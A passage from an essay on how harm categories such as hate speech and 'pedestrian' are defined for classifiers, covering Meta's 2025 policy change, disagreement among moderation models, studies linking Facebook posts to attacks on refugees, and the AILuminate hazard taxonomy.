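Treating a panel's vote as a pure procedure would also cause trouble for a classifier. Rawls insists that such a procedure makes an outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. A distribution of money is not fair merely because fair bets could have led to it. A filter that predicts how a panel would vote therefore lacks the panel's authority, however accurate its predictions. Two fair panels could also reach opposite verdicts on the same post, and both would be correct, so the filter would have no single correct label to learn. And people who believe that a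 post is plainly hateful are unlikely to accept that a vote made it harmless, just as they would not accept that an acquittal makes a guilty person innocent.

A regulator that defines "pedestrian" can face both kinds of question. Suppose it must decide whether kick-scooter riders should follow the rules for pedestrians or cyclists. If one option would lead to many more deaths, the regulator can choose wrongly however carefully it consults the public. If both options are equally safe, the choice is like deciding which side of the road to drive on, and a properly made decision is as correct as it can be. So even with a physical class, part of the boundary may have no correct position until somebody sets it.

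### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The central definition stayed almost the same. Meta had defined hate speech as direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, sex and gender identity. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* defines the renamed category in the same way. The more detailed rules changed a good deal:

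| Statement | Earlier policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people are mentally ill | Prohibited | Expressly allowed |
| Women should not serve in the military | Covered by the ban on economic exclusion | Expressly allowed |
| A transgender person is an "it" | Listed as dehumanising | No longer listed |
| Men are superior to women | Listed as a statement of inferiority | No longer listed |
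| Members of a religion should be in prison | Not expressly listed | Prohibited as political exclusion |

As the last row shows, Meta made some rules stricter. It also moved some. *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups* (Sharma, 2025) lists the rule against comparing Black people to farm equipment among the deletions, but the version of the policy online in late November 2026 prohibits the comparison as a harmful stereotype.

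Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that "mission creep" had made the company's rules too restrictive. He said Meta was dropping restrictions on topics often debated in politics, such as immigration and gender. Meta did not present the change as a discovery about hate speech. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke the policy on 6 January and complied with it two days later, although neither the post nor its readers had changed. A filter trained on examples labelled under the old policy would now remove posts that Meta allows.

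The new text is also unclear about expressions of contempt. Its introduction still states that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust" aimed at protected groups. The old list of such expressions included "I despise" and "I hate", but the new one includes only expressions suggesting that the target causes sickness, such as "make me vomit". A labeller who reads "I despise Catholics" has to decide whether the general statement or the shorter list takes priority. The published policy doesn't settle this, though someone at Meta may well have done so in internal guidance.

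The Oversight Board first responded in April 2025, with decisions in 11 cases. It said that the changes had not affected the outcomes, but that Meta had announced them hastily, departing from its regular procedure, and had not said publicly what human rights checks it had made, if any. The Board issued 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the changes might harm immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, among others, and report on its progress every six months. According to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025), the Board also wanted Meta to drop the word "transgenderism" from the policy, arguing that rules must be framed neutrally to be legitimate. The policy still contained the word in late November 2026.

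In Hart's terms, the Board is a scorer that can criticise the scoring rule but can't change it. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* promised to comply with the Board's decision on two posts about migration, but marked the recommendation to study the policy's effects on immigrants as "Assessing Feasibility". A slower process would have met the procedural part of the Board's complaint about haste. The Board's concern about harm to immigrants would remain even if Meta had consulted everybody.

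The cases also test the claim that breaking a written policy is an ordinary question of fact. One of the migration posts, from Germany, concerned immigrants and gang rape. A majority of the Oversight Board read it as a generalisation about immigrants and found that it broke the policy. A minority replied that the post did not state or imply that all or most immigrants are gang rapists. The members were applying the same rule to the same post but disagreed about what the post meant.

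In another case, the Board found that two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke a rule about hateful ideologies, but a majority voted to leave them up because of international standards on freedom of expression. A filter trained only on what the Board left up would have wrongly treated such posts as allowed under the rule.

### Whether a stipulated definition can miss its concept

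The main objection to stipulation is that a definition can be applied correctly and still fail to capture what it was meant to. If a government defined "literate" as "able to sign one's name", officials could measure literacy very accurately by that definition, but they would learn little about who can read. Similarly, Meta cannot be mistaken about what it has decided to prohibit as hate speech, but it can write a policy that leaves out hateful posts or covers harmless ones.

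Both sides in the dispute over Meta's policy seem to accept that there is a standard for hate speech outside Meta's rules. Critics think that calling gay people mentally ill is hateful whether or not Meta prohibits it. Kaplan thought the old rules went too far, which also implies such a standard. A platform could avoid the objection that its rules misdefine hate speech by calling the category "breaches of rule 12" and claiming nothing more for it. But it could not then tell users or advertisers that the filter protects them from hate speech.

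Social scientists have long faced this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. They call the extent to which a measurement captures its intended concept construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates four levels. Their main example is measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups:

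1. The **background concept** includes everything that people mean by demeaning text, about any social group.
2. The **systematised concept** is an explicit definition. It might cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease.
3. The **measuring instruments** are whatever people use to apply the definition, such as guidelines, trained labellers or a classifier, along with a procedure for adding up the patterns they find.
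4. The **measurements** are the resulting numbers for particular outputs.

A stipulated policy belongs at the second level. The stipulation argument is about whether labellers and filters apply the policy correctly, which Wallach and colleagues call an operational debate. The objection is about whether the policy captures the background concept, which they call a conceptual debate. A filter can apply the policy perfectly and still measure something other than the background concept.

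In an example from Wallach and colleagues' own work in industry, a list of demeaning patterns left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". The word sounds like a compliment, so developers who had never been described that way could easily overlook it. Measuring only how well labellers agreed on the listed patterns would not have revealed the gap. Wallach and colleagues recommend showing the definition to members of the groups concerned before anyone turns it into software, because outsiders find software much harder to criticise.

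They think machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. For example, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models were built with only a general definition of a stereotype, so the paid labellers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group could be one.

### The two disputes on the four levels

The same levels can be used to locate the disputes over hate speech against men and over wheelchair users:

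| Level | Hate speech | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people understand by hate speech | Everything people understand by a pedestrian |
| Systematised concept | A policy that includes men as possible targets, or one that excludes them | Arizona's definition, which includes most wheelchair users, or the nuScenes detection class, which leaves them out |
| Measuring instrument | Labellers and a text filter | Labellers and an object detector |
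| Measurement | A score for one message | A box in one image |

Both disputes are about which systematised concept to adopt, so better labellers or detectors would not settle either. They began differently, though. The gap in nuScenes apparently came from a shortage of examples, which is a practical problem with the instrument. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility can lead people to revise a definition. The risk is that the name stays the same, so people who hear that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians on nuScenes will probably assume that the figure includes people in wheelchairs.

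If a driving system's pedestrian class leaves out people in wheelchairs, the omission is easy to criticise once somebody points it out, because hardly anyone thinks a car should be less careful to avoid them. People agree on the purpose of the class, so they can use it to correct the definition. People who disagree about whether abuse of men is hate speech often disagree about the purpose of the category as well. Some want it to protect anybody from abuse over their identity, while others want it to address harm to groups that already have less power. This disagreement is about the background concept, so a more precise definition will not end it.

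Precision does show what people are disagreeing about. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, do this for fairness. They divide the features that might affect how a system treats people into morally decisive ones, d, which can justify different treatment, and morally arbitrary ones, s, which cannot. A system is fair if people who have the same decisive features face the same distribution of harms and benefits, F, whatever their arbitrary features:

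F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d)

If a speaker's membership of the group targeted by a slur is arbitrary, a filter that removes posts containing the slur must treat members and non-members alike. If membership is decisive, the filter may let members reclaim the word. People who agree on the equation can therefore still disagree about the filter. Truong and colleagues say their framework does not resolve such disagreements, though it gives the people affected something definite to discuss.

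### How far moderation models disagree

A developer who uses another company's classifier also adopts that company's boundary, often without seeing it. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models and the Perspective API. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also included a call to action.

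Seven systems scored the hateful sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, and their averages ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For the same hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417. The standard deviation across the systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed most closely on some of the worst slurs, where the standard deviation was around 0.1, so they do share some clear cases.

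These scores are not fully comparable because the services flag texts at different thresholds, which Fasching and Lelkes inferred to be about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a text it scored at 0.5 and Mistral's would not, while different scores can lead to the same verdict. Other differences are too large for the thresholds to matter. For example, Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. Whether praising white nationalists is hate speech depends on how the category is defined, and the two services effectively use different definitions.

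Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, in order to test the models' own concepts of it. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from different concepts and how much from poor measurement of the same one. They also used artificial sentences and models that are now old.

More recent comparisons have found similar disagreement:

- **News articles.** *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) examined three commercial services that tell advertisers which articles are safe to appear beside. They disagreed on 41.57% of the articles that all three had rated, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35.
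- **Language models' answers.** Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran four classifiers from safety benchmarks on the same answers. For most pairs of classifiers, Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two labellers, was below 0.20.
- **Bengali social media posts.** In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four language models labelled the same posts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56 for sentiment, below 0.39 for hateful content and about zero for sarcasm.

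The causes of disagreement probably differ. The classifiers that Gugg and colleagues compared were built for different tasks, such as detecting toxicity or detecting whether a model had refused a request, so they had little reason to agree. The result is mainly a reason not to treat them all as measures of "safety". In the Bengali result, models agreed much less on sarcasm than on harm categories, which suggests that harm categories are not the hardest to agree on.

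In the study of news articles, different levels of strictness cannot explain all of the disagreement. Of the services, IAS rated articles unsafe most often and Oracle least often, yet Oracle rated 21 articles unsafe that IAS rated safe. If the two had ranked articles in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, IAS would have flagged every article that Oracle flagged.

### Models that share a written policy

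If stipulation works, models should agree much more when they have the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and gave it to several models. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had an agreement of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, measured by Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. They agreed even more on other posts. However, the models also usually agreed when they had only short descriptions of the categories, so the full policy may not account for much of the agreement.

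The remaining cases included the disputes over rudeness and others over which kind of harm a post involved. One obscene post mocked Christ and then insulted the reader. Gemma labelled it as intolerance because it attacked Christian sentiment, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of its crude language. Across all the disputes, two of the researchers had low agreement on which model had decided better (kappa = 0.27). A scorer could end such disputes by choosing an answer, but the policy probably did not already contain one.

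A model may also fail to follow the policy it receives. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small language models moderate posts without a policy, then gave them a hate speech policy that was either more permissive or more restrictive than their own tendencies. When the policy required a different answer, the models changed theirs in only 48% to 73% of cases, and they were usually confident in the answers they kept. After further training on 1,500 examples of the restrictive policy, the two models followed it even less often, in only 21% and 12% of the conflicting cases. Larger models may do better, but a platform cannot assume that its filter applies a policy just because the policy is in the instructions.

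Such failures are hard to appeal if the system gives no reasons. Chance and Chang compared what different systems reveal. ShieldGemma takes a policy in plain language and returns a probability that a text violates it, without an explanation. WildGuard reports whether a text is harmful but not which kind of harm, although its makers have published their list of harms. A user whose post WildGuard flagged could read that list and still not know which category to dispute.

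## What evidence can show that a definition is wrong

Showing that a definition is wrong takes different evidence from showing that a label is wrong. Suppose a labeller marks a mannequin in a shop window as a pedestrian. Waymo's guideline excludes mannequins from the pedestrian class, so evidence that the figure is plastic shows that the label is wrong. But if a guideline excludes people in wheelchairs, labellers who leave them out make no error under that guideline, so showing that the guideline itself is wrong requires a standard outside it.

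For pedestrians, injuries can provide such a standard. For hate speech, it is disputed whether any later event could do the same.

### Checks on a pedestrian detector

Engineers can check a pedestrian label in several ways without asking another labeller. A figure printed on a billboard may look like a person in a camera image, but a laser scanner measures distances and will show a flat surface. Someone can also study later frames, recorded as the car approaches, or walk to the spot. In a staged test, engineers place a person or a dummy on a closed track, so they know the right answer before the sensors record anything. Dummies are safer, but a detector passes such a test by reporting the dummy as a pedestrian, and Waymo tells its labellers not to label dummies that way.

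These checks cannot settle whether a kick-scooter rider is a pedestrian, so evidence against the definition has to come from what happens when people use it.

If a company's cars hit wheelchair users more often per encounter than they hit people on foot, investigators can take the recorded scenes, replace the detector's output with the correct answer under the company's definition, and simulate what the car would have done. If the car now stops in time, the detector was at fault. The Tempe crash is this kind of evidence against Uber's software, because the woman the car struck was on foot and plainly a pedestrian. The definition is at fault if the car still hits the wheelchair user because the correct answer under that definition is "no pedestrian".

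This reasoning depends on what the class is for. Injuries count against the definition because engineers use the class to prevent collisions, but they would not count against a class that a city used only to estimate how many people walk to work. Injuries show that the car must protect wheelchair users, but not that wheelchair users are pedestrians. Engineers could protect them by widening the pedestrian class or by adding a separate class for which the car also brakes. Outcomes therefore test a whole scheme of classes better than they test the definition of any one word.

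### Reports, intentions and rulings

The target's report is the nearest equivalent to a closer look in harassment cases. The woman who received forty messages from a former colleague knows that she asked him to stop. If a labeller marked one of the messages as friendly without knowing this, her report is a good reason to change the label. It is weaker evidence that the messages amount to harassment, since she may exaggerate or blame herself.

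A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a definition is right, because content may harm readers who don't object to it. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan et al., 2025) reviewed 55 studies and found that people who see hateful content do not seem to feel more shock or revulsion at it. But exposure was associated with lower life satisfaction, and in experiments it increased depressive symptoms.

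Surveys of targets also depend on a definition. In *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research*, Matthes, Koban and colleagues (2025) examined 206 reviews of research on cyberbullying, hate speech and similar conduct. On average, about 10% of people had suffered or committed such conduct, but some studies reported rates above 70%. They attribute the variation mainly to differences in how studies define and measure the conduct. People apply their own definitions when asked whether they have experienced harassment, and researchers who instead list particular acts have already chosen a definition. Neither method gives a count that could test the definition independently.

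Complaints can still reveal that a list of categories has a gap. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find 575,000 posts about harm from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts, and grouped them without starting from an existing list. The groups included harms that experts' lists had overlooked, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. But Rowe and colleagues had to define AI harm before they could search for it, and in a check of 100 posts, only 70% of those the model had selected were about AI harm. They treat the posts as noisy traces of harm, not ground truth.

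Evidence of the speaker's intent can also correct a label if the definition includes intent, as many definitions of cyberbullying do. For example, a man's polite public questions to a colleague might be relabeled as cyberbullying if he wrote in a private chat that he meant to drive her off the forum. The chat would not change the label under a definition that leaves intent out, and it cannot show whether that definition should have included intent.

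Courts can settle whether speech is legal, so they provide an outside check on any platform that promises to remove only illegal posts. Tech Policy Press describes a study of deleted social media comments in Germany, France and Sweden, which found that most of the comments were legal. The researchers could not tell whether platforms, channel administrators or users had deleted them. The finding is also not evidence of error where a platform's rules are deliberately stricter than the law. The economists Müller and Schwarz (2025) argue in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that platforms should base their policies on existing laws. Courts could then correct many labels, but lawmakers can also define hate speech badly.

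### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

Studies of violence use evidence closer to crash data. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) investigated whether anti-refugee posts on Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. They had records of 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, including graffiti, arson and assault, and assigned them to 4,466 municipalities.

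They combined two measures of exposure. One was the weekly number of posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. The other was the share of each municipality's population that had been active on that page. If the posts contributed to violence, attacks should have risen most in places with many such users during weeks with many such posts.

This is what Müller and Schwarz found. They compared weeks one standard deviation above and below the average, a difference of about 123 posts, and municipalities one standard deviation apart in AfD page users, about 2.86 per 10,000 inhabitants. With an estimated coefficient of 0.369 for the two measures together, the difference in weekly attacks per 10,000 refugees was

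0.369 × 122.8 × 2.86 / 10,000 ≈ 0.013

The average was 0.038, so attacks were about a third higher.

Müller and Schwarz wanted to rule out the possibility that places with many AfD users might react more strongly to the news even without Facebook. They looked at eight major Facebook failures and 313 severe internet outages, each outage affecting one municipality in one week. During the internet outages, people in the affected places posted less on the AfD page. Attacks were about 70% below the average, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared. When the researchers assigned imaginary outages at random 500 times, 97% of the results were statistically weaker than the real one.

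Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads hatred that has other sources, and so tips some people into violence.

Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* doubted that an earlier draft could support the bold claims in the press. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) suggested that the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 might have caused both the posts and the attacks. The 2019 version compares municipalities within the same week, which removes any effect that was equal everywhere, but not a stronger reaction in AfD areas. The outages answer this objection better, because an outage in one town does not change the national news.

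Marginal Revolution also objected that the draft estimated general Facebook use from people active on Nutella's German page. Müller and Schwarz could locate only 21,915 of them, or about five per municipality. The 2019 version uses this measure as an additional check and the AfD page for its main results.

Another of the blog's objections, which matters more for definitions, is that an outage might reduce attacks because people cannot organise them, as a telephone failure might once have done, without changing what anyone thinks of refugees. Later evidence partly supports this. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied a German law that from January 2018 threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content promptly. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation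 of AfD followers in a municipality. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and a survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees.

### From outcomes to a boundary

Even if all these results are correct, they are little help in deciding which posts are hate speech. Müller and Schwarz counted every post on the AfD page that contained the word "refugee". They checked the content and found that most posts agreed with the party's positions, but disagreeing with refugee policy is not the same as hate speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used the Perspective API to score tweets for toxicity, not hate speech. Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, confirmed an American result linking Twitter to hate crimes, but exposure in that study was how much people used Twitter.

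To test a definition, researchers would have to compare posts just inside its boundary with similar posts just outside. Suppose a policy prohibits contempt for refugees but allows contempt for "illegal immigrants". If the permitted posts led to as many attacks as the prohibited ones, that would be evidence against the exemption, much as injuries to wheelchair users are evidence against a definition that leaves them out. If coordination turned out to be the main danger, the evidence would support removing a polite message that gives a time and place for an attack more than it would support banning insults.

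Such a study would be very difficult because attacks are rare, people see permitted and prohibited posts side by side, and an internet outage blocks both.

Distress is more common than violence and easier to study by experiment, but the evidence is still limited. Madriaza and colleagues report a large effect on depressive symptoms, about 1.1 standard deviations, but it comes from only two studies. They also found an association between exposure and violent behaviour offline, also based on two studies, but no direct effect on hate crimes. Their search ended in December 2021. Experiments also tend not to put participants in the position of the people under attack. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* acknowledges that its participants read hateful posts as judges rather than as targets.

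The studies do not share a definition, either. Matthes and colleagues found that researchers' definitions of hate cover anything from microaggressions to mass incitement. An average over such studies cannot show which definition is right.

### Harm that speech causes and wrongs that it constitutes

Better studies could test a definition of hate speech only if hate speech is wrong because of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists the nature of the harm among the questions that make the concept complex. Philosophers have answered this question in two main ways.

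On a causal account, hate speech is wrong because of its effects, such as violence, fear or prejudice. Simpson (2019), in *‘Won’t Somebody Please Think of the Children?’*, recommends justifying legal bans by hate speech's influence on children, because researchers could test whether this influence occurs. If they found that children absorb prejudice mainly from jokes, for example, that would be evidence against a definition that exempts jokes.

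On a constitutive account, some speech is itself a wrong, whatever its consequences. The philosopher Rae Langton develops this from J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". In one of her examples, a legislator in apartheid South Africa declares that Black people may not vote. His words take away their right to vote, which wrongs them even if none of them had planned to use it. Langton argues that racist speech can similarly rank people as inferior and make discrimination against them legitimate. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she stressed the idea of words or pictures that do something distinctive to members of a group, but did not offer a definition of hate speech.

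In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech attacks dignity, by which he means a person's public standing as an equal member of society. People with this standing can go about their lives assured that others will treat them decently. A poster announcing that Muslims are not welcome attacks both the standing and the assurance. Commentators disagree about how far Waldron sees the harm as an effect of the poster and how far he sees the poster itself as the harm. In *Words That Harm*, Bousquet accepts that defenders of this approach have to show that hate speech can erode dignity and that regulation can protect it. His own answer relies partly on what hate speech constitutes, rather than entirely on its later effects.

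If hate speech is a wrong in itself, no count of later attacks could refute a definition of it, because a racist notice is still racist if nobody acts on it. Evidence about the speaker's authority could still matter. The legislator's declaration takes away the vote only because he has authority, and the same sentence would have no such effect if a man in a pub said it. People can investigate whether a speaker has authority without waiting for consequences. A definition that treated every slur as an exercise of authority would be doubtful if most people who use slurs have none. The philosopher Ishani Maitra replies that a speaker can acquire authority when bystanders don't challenge him. On that view, a moderator would need to see how other people responded to the post.

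People can also test a constitutive definition with counterexamples. If a definition of hate speech covered a drag artist's description of himself, most people would conclude that it was too broad. But this evidence is itself a moral judgement, and people who judge the example differently have no reason to accept it. Injuries to wheelchair users are more persuasive evidence against a definition of "pedestrian" that excludes them, because people agree on what that class is for.

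A different problem for a causal account is that an accurate news report about a crime by a refugee might provoke more attacks than a racist pamphlet that nobody reads, so judging by effects alone would make the report hate speech but not the pamphlet. Supporters can include the pamphlet by judging kinds of speech by their usual effects, just as the law prohibits drunk driving although most drunk drivers get home without a crash. To exclude the news report, they also have to require hostile or demeaning content. In the published version of their study, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, so this requirement might separate many of the posts from the reports, but the attacks would not show what counts as demeaning.

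Critics of the constitutive account can grant that hate speech wrongs people and still doubt that the wrong is serious enough to justify a ban. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is also a wrong in itself, but no one thinks it should be illegal. Defenders could reply that public degradation is far worse than a missed lunch, or they could point to its effects. The second reply would make outcome studies relevant again, though more to the penalty than to the definition.

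### What fixes membership in the AILuminate hazards

Many harm categories are easier to test than hate speech. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve hazard categories. They divide the hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual ones, according to the harm that might follow and whether it depends on the setting. Sorting them by what makes a response belong to a category gives a different arrangement:

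| Hazard | What mainly fixes membership | What could show that a "violation" label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Physical effects | The response gives no practical help or encouragement |
| Suicide and self-harm | Physical effects, with intent | The activity does not aim at injury |
| Privacy | Effects on someone's security | The information was already public |
| Violent crimes | Legal status | The violence would be lawful |
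| Nonviolent crimes | Legal status | The conduct would be lawful |
| Sex-related crimes | Legal status | The conduct would be lawful |
| Child sexual exploitation | Legal status | The response only informs people about such abuse |
| Intellectual property | Legal status | The copyright has expired |
| Defamation | Legal status, with truth and reputation | The statement is true |
| Hate | Social norms | The response attacks people for their profession |
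| Sexual content | Social norms | The description is clinical |
| Specialised advice | A stipulated rule about disclaimers | The response contains a disclaimer |

Whether a response would help someone make an indiscriminate weapon depends on physics, chemistry or biology. Specialists could therefore show that every labeller was wrong, whatever society thought. This part of the category is about as independent of norms as "pedestrian" is. The definition also covers responses that encourage or endorse making such weapons, and a labeller has to interpret what the words mean to recognise those.

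Intellectual property depends much more on law than on physical effects. A chatbot that reproduces a novel may infringe copyright on the last day of the copyright term but not on the next day, although the text is the same. This makes the category conventional, but a labeller who overlooked the expiry date has still made a mistake that anyone can check.

A response counts as hate if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. AILuminate excludes political affiliation from these characteristics, but some definitions reviewed by Matthes and colleagues include it. A laboratory could not settle which list is right, and a court could settle it only for a particular law. Neither could provide a neutral test for whether a response demeans people.

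Defamation is a mixed case because it depends on both facts and social attitudes. Under AILuminate's definition, a response is unacceptable if it is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. Records can show that a statement is false, such as a claim that someone went to prison. Whether a statement injures a reputation depends on the community. A false statement that a man is gay may damage his standing in one town and make no difference in another. The definition also stipulates a time limit, allowing damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. It does not cover someone who died ten years ago, and a reader can find this gap without any evidence of harm.

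The self-harm category combines physical effects with intent. AILuminate allows responses that encourage smoking or extreme sports because injury is not the aim of either. Statistics showing that smoking kills many people would therefore count against the category's boundary only if the category were meant to prevent all serious injury.

Specialised advice is the clearest example of how labels can be correct even when the definition is poor. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice comes with a disclaimer, and not to judge its accuracy. Sound advice is therefore a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, while dangerous medical advice that has one can be acceptable. If patients were harmed by following advice that annotators had correctly passed, their injuries would be evidence against the rule for anyone who wanted it to protect patients.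 Ghosh and colleagues state, however, that their taxonomy was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm.

Developers can lose sight of these differences when they merge categories. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) reduced the twelve hazards to seven because some had little training data and others shared features that help a classifier detect them. They combined hate with defamation, since both attack an identifiable target. This may work well for detection, but the two need different evidence on appeal. Proving a statement true defeats a charge of defamation, but a message that demeans people for their religion can still contain a true statement. A user whose message was flagged under the combined category would not know which charge to answer.
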